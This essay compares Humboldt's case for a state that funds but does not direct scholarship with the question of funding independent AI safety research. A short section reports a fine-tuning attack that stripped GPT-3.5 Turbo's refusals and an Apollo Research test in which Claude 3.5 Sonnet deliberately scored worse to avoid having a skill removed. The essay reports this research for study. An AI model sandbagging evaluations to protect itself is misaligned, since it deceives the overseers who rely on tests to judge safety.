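# Humboldt's restrained state and the public funding of independent AI safety research

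## Prussia's new university and today's question about AI safety research

Wilhelm von Humboldt (1767–1835) was a Prussian linguist, diplomat and official. He ran the kingdom's schools and universities for sixteen months in 1809 and 1810, and in that time he secured the founding of the University of Berlin. He held that the state had a duty to supply the money and buildings that scholarship needs, but that it hindered scholarship whenever it interfered with the work itself.

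AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to detect and prevent it. The companies that build the most capable systems fund much of this work, and an unwelcome result can cost them money. Public funding is the obvious alternative, but a government that pays for research can also direct it. Humboldt faced a similar problem, because only the state could pay for a university of the size he wanted, and by his own account the state did harm whenever it interfered.

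### Defeat and a new university, 1806–1810

In October 1806 Napoleon's army beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt and then occupied Berlin. King Frederick William III fled with his court to the far east of the kingdom, and his government settled in Königsberg. Under the peace of Tilsit in July 1807, Prussia lost around half of its territory and population, owed France 120 million francs and had to support 150,000 occupying troops, according to *Wilhelm von Humboldt the unwavering idealist* (2017), a short biography by the German broadcaster DW. Morgan's *Where is von Humboldt's University now?* (2011) puts the lost land at a third. On either figure, the kingdom could not spend freely on scholars.

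Prussia's losses included the town of Halle, which went to Westphalia, a kingdom Napoleon had created. The French had already broken up Halle's university, the most important in Prussia, in 1806. Many other universities closed in these years. Östling (2018), in *Humboldt and the modern German university*, counts thirty-five in the German lands in 1789 and sixteen twenty-five years later.

In August 1807 two professors from Halle travelled to Memel, the Baltic port where the king was staying, and asked him on behalf of their colleagues to found a new institution in Berlin. He agreed within two weeks. The general treasury money that had gone to Halle would now go to Berlin, and an official was to recruit the best professors before anyone else did. The king is often quoted as explaining that the state had to replace through spiritual strength what it had lost physically. Historians have disputed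 whether he said this, but Östling, following the most detailed study of the matter, considers the quotation genuine.

Somebody had proposed a university in Berlin in 1784, before the defeat. The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher, who published the most widely read plan for the new university in 1808, acknowledged that students and teachers would find other Prussian towns cheaper and easier to reach. He justified choosing Berlin because it already had large libraries, an observatory, collections for zoology and anatomy, an academy of sciences and a big teaching hospital, the Charité. Of the two universities still available to Prussia, the king considered Frankfurt on the Oder too poorly equipped and Königsberg too far from the seat of government to serve as a substitute.

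The plan then stalled while French troops stayed in Berlin, which they did until December 1808, and the university had no definite organisation until Humboldt took charge. He had spent six years as Prussian envoy to the Vatican and came home unwillingly. In February 1809 he took over the section of the interior ministry that dealt with education and culture. He spent much of his time on schools. Under him, Prussia introduced a state examination for secondary-school teachers and made the Abitur, the school-leaving examination, the normal way into a university.

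Humboldt had written a plan for Berlin by 12 May 1809, and a formal proposal reached the king in July. Most reformers avoided the word "university", which was then associated with pedantry and privilege, but Humboldt kept it. He wanted the city's academies, institutes and collections to stay independent and work closely with the new university, because they would not be fully used without a link to its teaching.

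On 16 August 1809 the king, who was still in Königsberg, approved the proposal in a cabinet order, a written command from the monarch. He promised 150,000 thalers a year for the university and the city's other scholarly institutions together, gave the university the right to award degrees, and made it the owner of Prince Heinrich's palace in Berlin. Humboldt had at first also wanted land, so that the university could fund itself from the income, but it got treasury money instead.

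Humboldt resigned in June 1810, before the university opened, and went to Vienna as ambassador. Tenorth, in *Die ‚Humboldt(sche)‘ Universität*, attributes the resignation to the government's refusal to grant his office the standing he wanted, not to any dispute over the principles of scholarship. Teaching began that October, without ceremony, in a city that had been through years of famine. Östling gives 262 students and 25 professors for the first term, while DW gives 256 students and Morgan gives 33 professors in the initial group. The famous professors included Schleiermacher in theology, Johann Gottlieb Fichte in philosophy and Carl von Savigny in law. The university had no substantial statutes for its first six years.

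### Wissenschaft, university and academy

The purpose of all this was Wissenschaft. The usual English translation, "science", is too narrow, because the German word covers all systematic scholarship, including the study of Greek grammar as well as planets. *On the Internal and External Organization of the Higher Academic Institutions*, the English version of a memorandum from Humboldt's time in office, uses "knowledge", which is closer but loses the sense of something people do. Humboldt wrote in the German original, *Ueber die innere und äußere Organisation der höheren wissenschaftlichen Anstalten in Berlin*, that schools deal in finished knowledge, while the higher institutions treat Wissenschaft as a problem that nobody has fully solved or ever will, and so never stop doing research. A schoolboy might learn the accepted account of how Rome was governed, while a university student would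 go to the sources with his professor and might find the account wrong. In Humboldt's view, professors and students were both there for Wissenschaft, rather than the professors being there for the students.

Little of this was new in 1810. In the eighteenth century, Göttingen and Halle had already expected their professors to do research and had run seminars where students and teachers discussed it. Tenorth credits Berlin only with requiring research in every discipline and applying that standard to its degrees and appointments.

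An academy of sciences, unlike a university, was a society of established scholars who presented their work to one another for criticism. It had no students, and in Humboldt's scheme it elected its own members. Berlin's academy was more than a century old when the university opened. Humboldt thought university teachers in Germany had done more to extend knowledge than academicians had. Lecturing helped them, he thought, because some of their listeners were thinking for themselves. He therefore considered the common view, that academies extend knowledge and universities pass it on, unfair to the universities.

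Humboldt distinguished the university from the academy by their distance from the state. A university educates the young, including the state's future officials, so the state has a direct interest in its condition. An academy is concerned with Wissenschaft alone, and Humboldt wanted it to be the corporation most independent of the state. He admitted that such a body might do too little with its freedom, and he was ready to take the risk. The risk was real, since by Tenorth's account everybody agreed in 1810 that the Berlin academy was desolate as a place of scholarship. Humboldt hoped that rivalry with the university would keep both active.

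The state had set up the new university, and its professors were in effect state officials. The government appointed them and paid their salaries, and Humboldt wanted the faculties to have little say in the choice. A professor could speak without restraint in his own field. Outside it, as Morgan explains, he was under the same restrictions as any other citizen and official. The professors also managed a good deal themselves, electing the deans who headed the faculties and nominating the rector who headed the university. Humboldt wanted scholars to be free in their work, but the university as a whole was not independent of the state, and he did not ask for it to be.

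### What AI safety research is and who pays for it

Today's most capable AI systems are models, which are very large programs trained on text and other data. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and sell these models. Safety researchers try to find out how a model could do serious damage, through misuse or its own behaviour, and how to prevent it.

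Two studies illustrate the work. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, Stanford and IBM published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* OpenAI had trained its model GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests, but it also let customers pay to train the model further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues used this service to train the model on only ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This cost less than twenty cents, and afterwards the model followed nearly any harmful instruction. Further training on harmless examples also weakened the refusals, though not as much.

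The other study, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, is about a model's own conduct. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models, published it in 2024. In one of their tests, they gave a model a goal that required mathematical skill and then set it an arithmetic test. A file it could read contained a notice that the developer would remove its arithmetic skill if it scored above 50 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do the arithmetic, but it scored far worse with that threat than without it. Anyone who relies on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release has to consider that it may give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly.

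Both groups reported on products that companies were selling at the time. A developer might prefer that nobody ran or published such a study, so it matters who pays the researchers.

Most funding for AI safety research comes from AI developers, private foundations and governments. Developers employ their own safety researchers and also give money to outsiders. Private foundations support research groups at universities and non-profit organisations. The best known of these foundations is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Governments award grants through their research councils, and some now have their own institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. A researcher may well be funded by more than one of these sources.

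### The question, and two ways of asking it

Can a state fund AI safety research so that the research depends on neither the developers nor the government of the day?

The last phrase is needed because a state is different from its government. The state is the lasting body, with its laws, courts and treasury. The government of the day is a set of ministers who will be out of office in a few years. Ministers may lose interest in the research, or they may have staked their reputation on attracting AI companies, in which case they will not welcome a finding that a model is dangerous. If they can then stop the work, public funding has only made the researchers dependent on someone else. Humboldt had less reason to make this distinction, because Prussia in 1809 had no elected parliament and no change of government by election. When he wrote of the state, he meant the king and his officials.

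Humboldt's case raises a historical question and a practical one, and answering one does not settle the other. The historical question is what Prussia paid, whom it appointed, and how far it then left them alone. Humboldt's memorandum is poor evidence for that. Tenorth dates it to about 1809 and finds no trace of it in the deliberations over the founding of the university. It breaks off at the heading of a chapter on the academy, and it was unknown until the historian Bruno Gebhardt discovered it near the end of the nineteenth century. It became famous as the charter of the modern university only after that. Tenorth calls much of what people have since built on it a myth, though he has no doubt that Humboldt was the central figure in the founding. In the official files, Humboldt appears as a practical politician who knew how to use power and was willing to compromise.

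The practical question is which parts of the Prussian arrangement would work now for AI safety research. A bad record in Prussia would not by itself refute Humboldt's argument, since the fault might lie in something a modern state could do differently, such as how it appropriates the money. Even a good record would not be enough to recommend the arrangement, because the state could buy a classical scholar in Berlin the books he worked from, while an AI safety researcher often needs access to the internals of a model that belongs to a developer.

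## Humboldt's argument that the state must pay and hold back

Humboldt, in *On the Internal and External Organization of the Higher Scientific Institutions*, gave reasons why the state should both pay and hold back, but he spread them over several pages, among remarks on schools, lecturing and the German character. Put in order, they make an argument with six premises:

1. People do research of their own accord, without the state.
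2. Research on a large scale needs external means: money, buildings, posts and rules.
3. The state has a duty to supply these means.
4. The state hinders research whenever it interferes, and even the means do some harm.
5. Research is never finished, so nobody can order its results.
6. Institutions that pursue their own ends also serve the state's ends, and in ways the state could not have managed itself.

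Humboldt concluded that the state should supply the means, choose able people, protect their freedom and otherwise leave them to their work. "Restrained guarantor" is a modern label for such a state.

### Why the state has to pay

Humboldt began by imagining the learned institutions without the state. He was left with the intellectual life of people drawn to research by leisure or an inner urge. One man would study alone, another would join others of his own age, and a third would gather pupils around him. The state can give this loose and accidental activity a firmer form, but it does not produce it.

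Schleiermacher had made the same point at greater length in his 1808 plan, *Gelegentliche Gedanken über Universitäten in deutschem Sinn*. He argued that nobody can complete a science alone, so people who want knowledge have to share it, and they form associations without anyone telling them to. He did not see how a state could ever have thought of gathering completely scattered knowledge, except where a small educated people rules over an uneducated one and wants to awaken its desire to know.

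The mention of leisure points to a weakness, because anyone who studies without pay needs another source of income. Humboldt had one, but a poor man with the same curiosity would have done little research. Much of the scholarship Humboldt admired also came from universities that German princes founded and paid for. His premise still holds if it is only about motive, since a state that pays a poor scholar gives him the leisure, while the wish to find something out is still his own. That is enough for the later premises, because if the activity does not start with the state, officials have no special knowledge of how it should go.

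Humboldt stated the second premise in half a sentence, saying that any activity on a broader scale must have external forms and means. Schleiermacher was more specific. He thought that as scholarly associations grow, they need many kinds of equipment and the legal power to deal with others as a body, and that only the state could provide these. This is convincing for legal standing, which nobody else can grant, but less so for money, because a church, a rich patron or fee-paying students can also support a scholar.

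Humboldt did not say why the duty to pay should fall on the state, but his reading suggests an answer. Von der Burg (2014), in *Die bildungspolitischen Thesen Wilhelm von Humboldts*, traces Humboldt's early political ideas partly to Adam Smith. Humboldt heard about Smith's economics in lectures by his teacher Christian Wilhelm Dohm, and very probably learned more from his friend Friedrich Gentz, who by December 1790 had worked through *The Wealth of Nations* three times. Smith gave the state three tasks: defence against foreign enemies, the administration of justice, and public institutions that no individual or small group would maintain out of self-interest. An observatory or a great library fits the third description, since most people who eventually benefit from it will never pay for it.

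On this reading, private patrons may give what they like, and the state must supply what they don't. But Smith's third task covers only institutions that are useful to the public, so the reading makes Humboldt's third premise depend on his sixth, that free scholarship does the state and its people some good. If the sixth premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the state has a duty to pay.

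### The harm done by interference and by money

Humboldt wrote that the state is "always an impediment as soon as it interferes" and that scholarship would go infinitely better without it. Taken literally, this contradicts much of what he wrote next. A little later he gave the state the choice of scholars. He also asked it to guard against the institutions themselves, because a new institution soon takes on a certain spirit and tends to stifle any other.

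Tenorth concludes that Humboldt's plan gave the state a powerful role, far more powerful than later admirers of the "idea" of the university have acknowledged. He also notes that Humboldt had a low opinion of professors. In letters to his wife, Humboldt called them the most unruly class of people and the hardest to satisfy, full of envy and the desire to rule, each convinced that only his own subject deserved support. He told her that directing scholars was not much better than running a troupe of comedians.

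The contradiction disappears if one separates a scholar's work from its conditions. The work is what he investigates and concludes. The conditions include who holds a post, what the rules are, and whether colleagues can silence a rival. Humboldt wanted the state to stay out of the work but take an active role in the conditions. The two overlap, because an official who appoints chemists of only one school also influences much of what they study and conclude. Humboldt's safeguard was the official's own understanding. He expected a state that saw its role correctly to interfere ever more humbly.

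Humboldt added that even when the state supplies money and buildings in the best possible way, their mere existence does damage, because they are foreign to intellectual work and drag it down to a lower level. In a passage of the memorandum that von der Burg quotes, Humboldt warned against treating the accumulation of "dead collections" as the main thing, since they can easily dull the mind. He observed that the richest academies and universities had not always had the deepest scholarship.

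Humboldt had seen something like this twenty years before, when he visited the military academy in Stuttgart in September 1789. By then the academy also taught many nonmilitary subjects. In his diary, which von der Burg also quotes, he praised the capable teachers, the large and comfortable building, the library and the clean, airy dormitories. But the pupils wore uniforms and marched to meals, and a boy who wanted to study alone had only the restless dormitory, or a classroom between lessons. Humboldt judged this regimented upbringing entirely harmful.

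Humboldt held that the state should pay for research even though payment itself corrupts it. Part of his reason was that large-scale research needs resources, so it cannot be had without some harm. He also argued that this harm obliges the state to understand scholarship from the inside, so that it can repair whatever it has spoiled, even through no fault of its own. The state cannot meet that obligation by withdrawing.

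A further answer, which Humboldt did not spell out, is that the harm in this passage comes from the means themselves, whoever supplies them. A patron's gift or a company's salary would drag research down just as a royal grant does. The passage therefore gives an AI safety researcher no reason to prefer an AI developer's money to the state's. It is an argument against taking money from anyone, and without money most research would never happen.

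The growing cost of research makes the problem worse. Thorsten Nybom, in *Baltic Worlds* (2010), writes that science in the later nineteenth century became a collective industry that needed organisation and, above all, money. Humboldt's "solitude and freedom" came to look obsolete, and rising costs led to targeted funding, which affected the universities' autonomy. If external means do harm, they should do the most harm in the subjects that depend on them most heavily.

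A defender of Humboldt can fairly reply that he objected to mistaking collections for scholarship, not to owning them. He counted Berlin's libraries and collections, which he called the "lifeless institutes", among its higher institutions, beside the university and the academy. But this reply doesn't go far enough, because Humboldt was thinking mainly of the philologist, who can risk annoying people because he has his own books. A chemist who can do nothing without a laboratory has to keep its owner content.

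### Why nobody can order the results

Humboldt thought that the internal organisation of a university or academy depended entirely on treating Wissenschaft as never finished. He argued that once people imagine they can assemble it from outside by collecting facts, it is lost to both scholarship and the state. He wanted scholars to work together continuously, without compulsion or a set purpose. This suggests that nobody can order the results, because whoever orders a particular result must already know what it will be, which leaves nothing to investigate.

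Governments, however, usually order answers to questions. A ministry that does not know whether a certain AI model could help someone build a weapon can pay a team to find out. Humboldt's premise does not show that such a commission must fail.

Humboldt himself left room for the state to commission research. He wrote that the state must not use its academy as a technical committee or demand from its universities anything that relates directly to itself, but he qualified this with "on the whole" and announced exceptions for the universities. Scholars also set questions for one another. Schleiermacher describes academies publishing problems for outsiders to solve, partly to get help with investigations that could not be made everywhere and partly to find out who was doing serious work. Humboldt's premise therefore supports less than his admirers tend to claim. It rules out prescribing a conclusion,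 and it makes fixing a whole programme of research in advance unwise, because the next question often depends on the last answer. But it allows a state to commission particular studies alongside the free work.

Humboldt's confidence that free research would cover the whole field is harder to defend. He thought that if scholars pursued Wissenschaft in the right spirit, nobody would need to attend to anything else, because unity and completeness would each lead to the other. This relied on a philosophical view that the mind derives everything from one original principle, shapes everything towards an ideal, and joins the principle and the ideal in a single idea. He believed that this tendency was part of the German national character, so one only had to prevent its suppression.

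By Nybom's account, modern science ended the belief that philosophy could unify all knowledge. By the later nineteenth century, German scholars were dividing knowledge into the natural sciences and the humanities. Without that belief, we have no reason to expect free researchers to cover every subject that matters. They may crowd into fashionable subjects and neglect a dangerous question for decades. Humboldt could best answer this by pointing to the task he gave the state, which was to choose people who would bring both strength and variety of talent. A government that notices a gap can appoint someone who already wants to work on it, and then give them no instructions.

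### What the state gets in return

In his last premise, Humboldt promised that when universities and academies achieve their own final purpose, they also fulfil the state's purposes, and from "a much more elevated perspective". He thought they could bring together far more than the state could, and use forces the state cannot set in motion.

Humboldt believed that knowledge changes how a person acts only if it comes from within that person, and that character and action matter more to the state than knowledge and talk. On this view, a judge who studied law by arguing over its sources will handle a case that no rule covers better than a judge who memorized the rules.

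A finance minister could object that he has no way of checking this, because the benefits are remote and nobody can put a figure on them. Humboldt asked the state to hold an "inner conviction" that they would come, but a scholar who only wanted a salary would say the same. When Humboldt needed the king's money, he gave other reasons as well. According to Tenorth, Humboldt's proposals to the king stressed that strong demand from students would help Berlin's economy. In his formal proposal of July 1809, quoted in Pachner's *Bildung als freie Selbsttätigkeit oder staatliche Schulorganisation* (2020), he also recommended such institutions for their influence beyond the country's borders.

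The practical benefits and the lofty one may still have the same cause. Students would travel to Berlin only if its scholarship was good, and Humboldt thought it would be good only if it was free. But this claim about how research works needs evidence from actual cases, and he offered little.

### The earlier case against state education

Seventeen years before the memorandum, Humboldt had argued that the state should have nothing to do with education. He wrote *The Limits of State Action*, first translated into English as *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, in 1791 and 1792, when he was in his mid-twenties. In it he held that the true end of man is "the highest and most harmonious development of his powers". He thought this development required freedom and a variety of situations, and that the more the state interfered, the less variety people had. In a passage that FEE, an American free-market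 foundation, quotes, he therefore confined the state to providing security, which citizens cannot procure for themselves.

Humboldt had not always thought the state should hold back. In July 1789 he told Dohm that the state should make it possible and easy for citizens to use the means to their own welfare. According to the diary entry that von der Burg reports, Dohm replied that farming, factories, trade, enlightenment and morality did better without the state.

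Humboldt applied this to schools. In the passages Pachner cites, he argued that public education always carries the spirit of the government, so it presses people into a civic form and makes them more alike. He concluded that it lay wholly outside the proper limits of state action. Von der Burg adds the argument that parents take more trouble when the state does not do the job for them, and that educators are better when their fate depends on the success of their work rather than on promotion by the state. The point about educators would count equally against the salaried professors of Berlin.

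The Prussian censors made difficulties over the book, a publisher turned it down, and Gentz, who had been sympathetic, became a critic. Karl von Dalberg, a high churchman to whom Humboldt had shown the manuscript, answered him with a defence of a strongly interventionist state. *The Limits of State Action* (2021), a scholarly chapter with the same title as Humboldt's book, presents their debate as a clash between followers of Kant and followers of the older philosophers Leibniz and Wolff. Humboldt put the manuscript away, and only parts of it appeared at the time, in two journals.

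In September 1809, Humboldt's plan for the state's schools, *The Königsberg and the Lithuanian School Plan*, set out a general education in three stages, elementary school, secondary school and university, with a common foundation for the day labourer and the scholar. The state had to ensure that a pupil with the ability and the time could complete all three. It is hard to see how this differs from the public education he had once ruled out.

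Scholars have explained the change in several ways, and some deny that much changed. Pachner calls it a break and complains that earlier interpreters often obscured it. He argues that Humboldt saw the state as the opponent of freedom in 1792 and as its guarantor in 1809. He explains the break partly by Humboldt's change of mind about compulsory state schooling, which he attributes partly to Fichte's *Addresses to the German Nation*, a series of patriotic lectures that called on the state to educate everyone.

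Pachner also gives weight to Humboldt's change of office. Humboldt had been a private critic of the state and now headed a government department, with orders to reform the schools, while Prussia was changing from an absolute monarchy into a more modern state. His letters show the pressure he was under. In 1809 he told a correspondent that it would be best to lift all censorship except political censorship, but that he did not think he could put this through. In a report to the king he promised to strengthen religious feeling through the clergy and the schools, a role he had denied the state in 1792. Pachner suggests that some of the report's wording reflects a power struggle inside the ministry.

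Others think Humboldt held one consistent view. Von der Burg reads the early book as allowing the state to provide schools purely as a material means, so long as they do not mould children to a fixed pattern. *Humboldt, Wilhelm von*, a libertarianism.org entry, presents the later reforms as an attempt to encourage the individuality that he had made the goal of education in 1792. In *Humboldt's State*, Bentley (2021) warns against reading the early book as a complaint about the size of government, because the state Humboldt knew was much smaller than the one his nineteenth-century readers had in mind.

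On schools, Pachner has the better case, since "wholly outside" leaves little room for a state school system. On research, the case that Humboldt was consistent is much stronger, and Pachner himself finds that the memorandum departs least from the early book of all Humboldt's writings from 1809. In both texts, the state's task is to do what citizens cannot do for themselves. In 1792 Humboldt thought that this meant security, and by 1809 he had added the external means of research. He had also insisted in 1792 that a reform must be necessary and not merely useful, and the memorandum keeps to that standard by treating the means as something that has to exist. His warning against interference hardly changed. Someone who shares the young Humboldt's suspicion of the state can therefore accept public money for research, provided that private money falls short.

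### Kant and Schleiermacher on the state and the university

Immanuel Kant had dealt with the same problem in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), after facing it himself. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), his 1793 book on religion outraged King Frederick William II and his minister Wöllner, who threatened to punish him if he published more on the subject. Kant promised to stop. When the king died in 1797, Kant considered himself released from the promise and published his defence of intellectual freedom the following year.

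Kant's solution was to divide the university into the "higher" faculties of theology, law and medicine and the "lower" faculty of philosophy. He explained, in a passage quoted in a reader's review on LibraryThing, that a faculty counts as higher only if its teachings interest the government itself, while the lower faculty looks after the interests of scholarship. The government is interested because it rules people partly through the clergymen, judges and doctors whom the higher faculties train. González Fisac (2020), in *El conflicto con la Facultad de Filosofía*, stresses that Kant regarded this interest as legitimate. The state could therefore require theologians to teach approved doctrines, and philosophers had the official task of examining those doctrines.

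Humboldt went further than Kant and wanted the state to hold back from the work of every faculty. His main distinction was between the university and the academy. Kant's division between faculties is easier to enforce, since a minister can see which faculty a professor belongs to and has to hold back from only some subjects. Its drawback is that the government keeps control of teaching in the subjects it cares about most, and has to tolerate criticism from the faculty it leaves free.

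Schleiermacher was closer to Humboldt in his premises and much more suspicious of the state. In his account, the state notices that a scholarly association is useful and gradually absorbs it, until nobody can tell whether scholars or officials founded it. He thought the state works only for itself and values knowledge for its immediate use, so it favours large stocks of facts and tries to restrain more philosophical inquiry. Scholars entangled in government business give way to this, and if enough of them do, their association becomes a mere facility for the state's use.

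Schleiermacher thought that scholars had to resist the state by trying to give it a worthier way of thinking and, where that failed, by building up their own standing and working towards independence. Humboldt, himself an official, hoped that officials would come to understand the matter and restrain themselves, but Schleiermacher expected a struggle that scholarship would usually lose where a single powerful state covers the whole area of a language.

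Germany was at least better off in that respect, because it consisted of many states that shared one language. Schleiermacher observed that such states leave scholarship more freedom, if only for the sake of their own prestige. But he also saw harm in their rivalry, because some governments used money alone to lure scholars away from poorer states, and others stopped their subjects from taking part in scholarship abroad. He therefore thought a scholar's freedom depended partly on how many states there were and how they behaved towards one another, a condition Humboldt does not include among his premises.

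### The memorandum's reputation and the "Humboldt model"

The unfinished memorandum played no part in the founding of the university and remained unknown until 1896. Tenorth adds that it could not have served as a plan anyway. Humboldt left open the practical questions of finance, recruitment and statutes, and the university he described matches neither the statutes Berlin later adopted nor the university's self-image.

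Humboldt's memorandum became famous at the university's centenary in 1910, and people soon used it for purposes he would hardly have recognised. Nybom gives the example of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which the theologian Adolf von Harnack and Friedrich Althoff, a powerful ministry official, promoted as a home for research institutes outside the universities. They found support in the newly discovered memorandum's phrase "lifeless institutes". Humboldt had meant libraries and collections, and he had praised teaching as a stimulus to research, but they used the phrase to help justify separating research from the university.

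Historians disagree about whether other universities ever followed a "Humboldt model". In 2001 Sylvia Paletschek asked whether such a model had spread through the German universities in the nineteenth century, and in 2002 she published an article on "the invention of the Humboldtian university" in the first half of the twentieth. Tenorth cites her as the leading critic among those who see the model as only an invented tradition. He also cites Dieter Langewiesche, who wrote in 2010 about the Humboldtian university as a national myth in how German universities saw themselves under the Empire and the Weimar Republic. Nybom notes that people hardly mentioned Wilhelm von Humboldt in nineteenth-century debates on university policy, but often cited his younger brother Alexander, the naturalist.

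On the other side, Charles McClelland called Berlin "the mother of all research universities" in the title of a 2017 book. Tenorth defends a more modest version of that view. He argues that Berlin gave the research university a distinct form but did not invent it. Other countries followed Berlin's example but adapted it to their own institutions. He also does not accept that Humboldt's reputation as the founder was a late invention. A south German educator named Baur wrote in 1862 that everyone knew the university to be Humboldt's creation.

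These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. People in the nineteenth century could know that Humboldt had founded the university and still not use his theory of it, because almost nobody had read the memorandum. So Paletschek and Langewiesche are right about the doctrine, and Tenorth is right about the institution and its founder.

The ministers who paid for Germany's universities were not following Humboldt's memorandum, which lay in an archive for most of a century. This does not make his argument wrong, but it means that the 
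universities' success is not evidence for it, although admirers have credited his principles with making them world leaders in many subjects by 1900. Nybom attributes their international influence mainly to an exceptional growth of scientific creativity, and only secondarily to how they were organised.

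## What independence from AI developers means

Humboldt wanted the Berlin academy to make particular decisions, such as whom to elect, independently of the state that paid for it. AI safety researchers who call themselves independent usually mean that no developer pays them, but a developer may still be able to retaliate against them for a finding.

### Independent of whom, and in which decision

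A researcher is independent of another party if that party cannot punish the researcher for an unwelcome choice or finding, for example by cancelling a grant, dismissing the researcher or closing an account. Since everyone depends on someone, we learn little from hearing that a researcher is independent unless we also know who the other party is and which decision is at stake.

When Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in a study, OpenAI could not fire them because they worked elsewhere. But they relied on a service that OpenAI sold and could have closed to them. They were independent of OpenAI in drawing their conclusions, and much less so in choosing what to test next.

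Whether a researcher is independent of an AI developer depends on what the developer could do to them, even if it has never done it. A researcher whose grant from the developer is due for renewal may soften a sentence without being asked. Independence also comes in degrees. A group that would lose a twentieth of its income by annoying a developer is freer to criticize it than a group that would lose all of its income.

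Independence differs from neutrality, which means having no preference about the result, though people often confuse the two. A campaigner who wants to stop AI development may be entirely independent of developers and still hope for alarming findings. A developer's employee may not mind how a test comes out but isn't independent, because the developer can fire them. Independence doesn't guarantee competence either, since a researcher whom nobody can punish may still run a bad experiment.

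Researchers can work with AI developers and still be independent of them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI systems, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to assess the risks of their models. Such contact makes researchers dependent on a developer only if they need it and the developer can end it.

The definition leaves out influence that doesn't depend on a threat. People who know a company's staff socially and share their outlook may overlook the same problems. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* raises this worry about the organisations that monitor Anthropic, many of which employ people whose worldview is much like that of Anthropic's staff. No rule about money would fix this, though a wider range of funders might help.

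A developer can put pressure on a researcher through five channels:

- money, when the developer pays for the research and could stop;
- jobs, when it employs the researcher or might do so later;
- the choice of questions, when it decides or steers what the researcher studies;
- model access, when the researcher needs its permission to examine a model;
- permission to publish, when it can delay a report or cut parts of it.

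AI companies can influence an evaluator without funding it. METR takes no money from them, but when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

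### Money and jobs

A funder's power over a researcher depends on how much of the budget it supplies and how easily the researcher could replace that money. Coefficient Giving is the only funder of Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the terms as $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. No developer can take this money away, but Coefficient could decline to renew it. Resolution hopes to have several funders later, and it mentions the wealth that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing may bring.

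Developers also support safety research by giving researchers free use of their products. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its Tinker service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Researchers can spend such credits only with the company that gave them. METR also uses what it calls significant amounts of free tokens, the units companies use to meter the use of their models. METR's statement that it has never accepted funding from AI companies is accurate for cash, but it would face a bill if the companies began to charge for tokens.

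Some organisations have rules about whose money they take. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers, according to Transformer. Several other safety non-profits have published no policy on gifts from developers' staff.

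Apollo Research, whose test of deliberate underperformance appeared earlier, takes another view in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Companies already pay their own financial auditors, so there is a precedent. Payment also means evaluators don't have to depend on donations. But if the developer can switch to a more lenient evaluator the next year, the fee gives it the power over the evaluator that independence rules out. The fee would do less harm if the developer had to pay it regardless of who did the evaluation, and someone else chose the evaluator.

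Jobs give a developer influence, especially over its own employees, who could lose their salary and perhaps shares. An outside researcher who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years also has a reason not to embarrass it now. The more that job would raise the researcher's pay, the stronger the reason.

Non-profits have tried to narrow the pay gap. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still cannot fill its posts, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. It had 35 staff at the time. Resolution says it pays well above what non-profits and universities normally offer but won't match the shares that leading developers give their employees.

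Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Ben Smith that the government institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere had struggled to keep their staff (*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). Berger did not say why, but pay is a likely reason, since few civil servants earn close to half a million dollars. A state that wants researchers to stay independent of developers therefore has to consider what those researchers could earn by leaving.

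People move in both directions between AI developers and outside organisations. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, now works at Anthropic. Coefficient has begun looking for employees of the leading AI companies who might leave to start safety organisations. Berger expects that regulators will eventually hire some of the people his foundation supports.

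These moves spread knowledge that outsiders would otherwise lack. A former employee knows which internal records to ask for, and her old employer can no longer fire her. If she has kept her shares, though, she loses money whenever her findings lower the company's value. This loss requires no action by the company, so strictly speaking it makes her less neutral rather than less independent. An evaluator should still care about it, and can ask new staff to sell their shares.

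### The evidence that funding shapes findings

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where companies pay for many trials of their own products. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

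Sponsored studies were more likely to find that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 in 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a drug, about 64 in 100 studies paid for by its manufacturer would favour it. Sponsored studies were also more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, with a ratio of 1.34 (29 papers). Only four papers compared findings about harm, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

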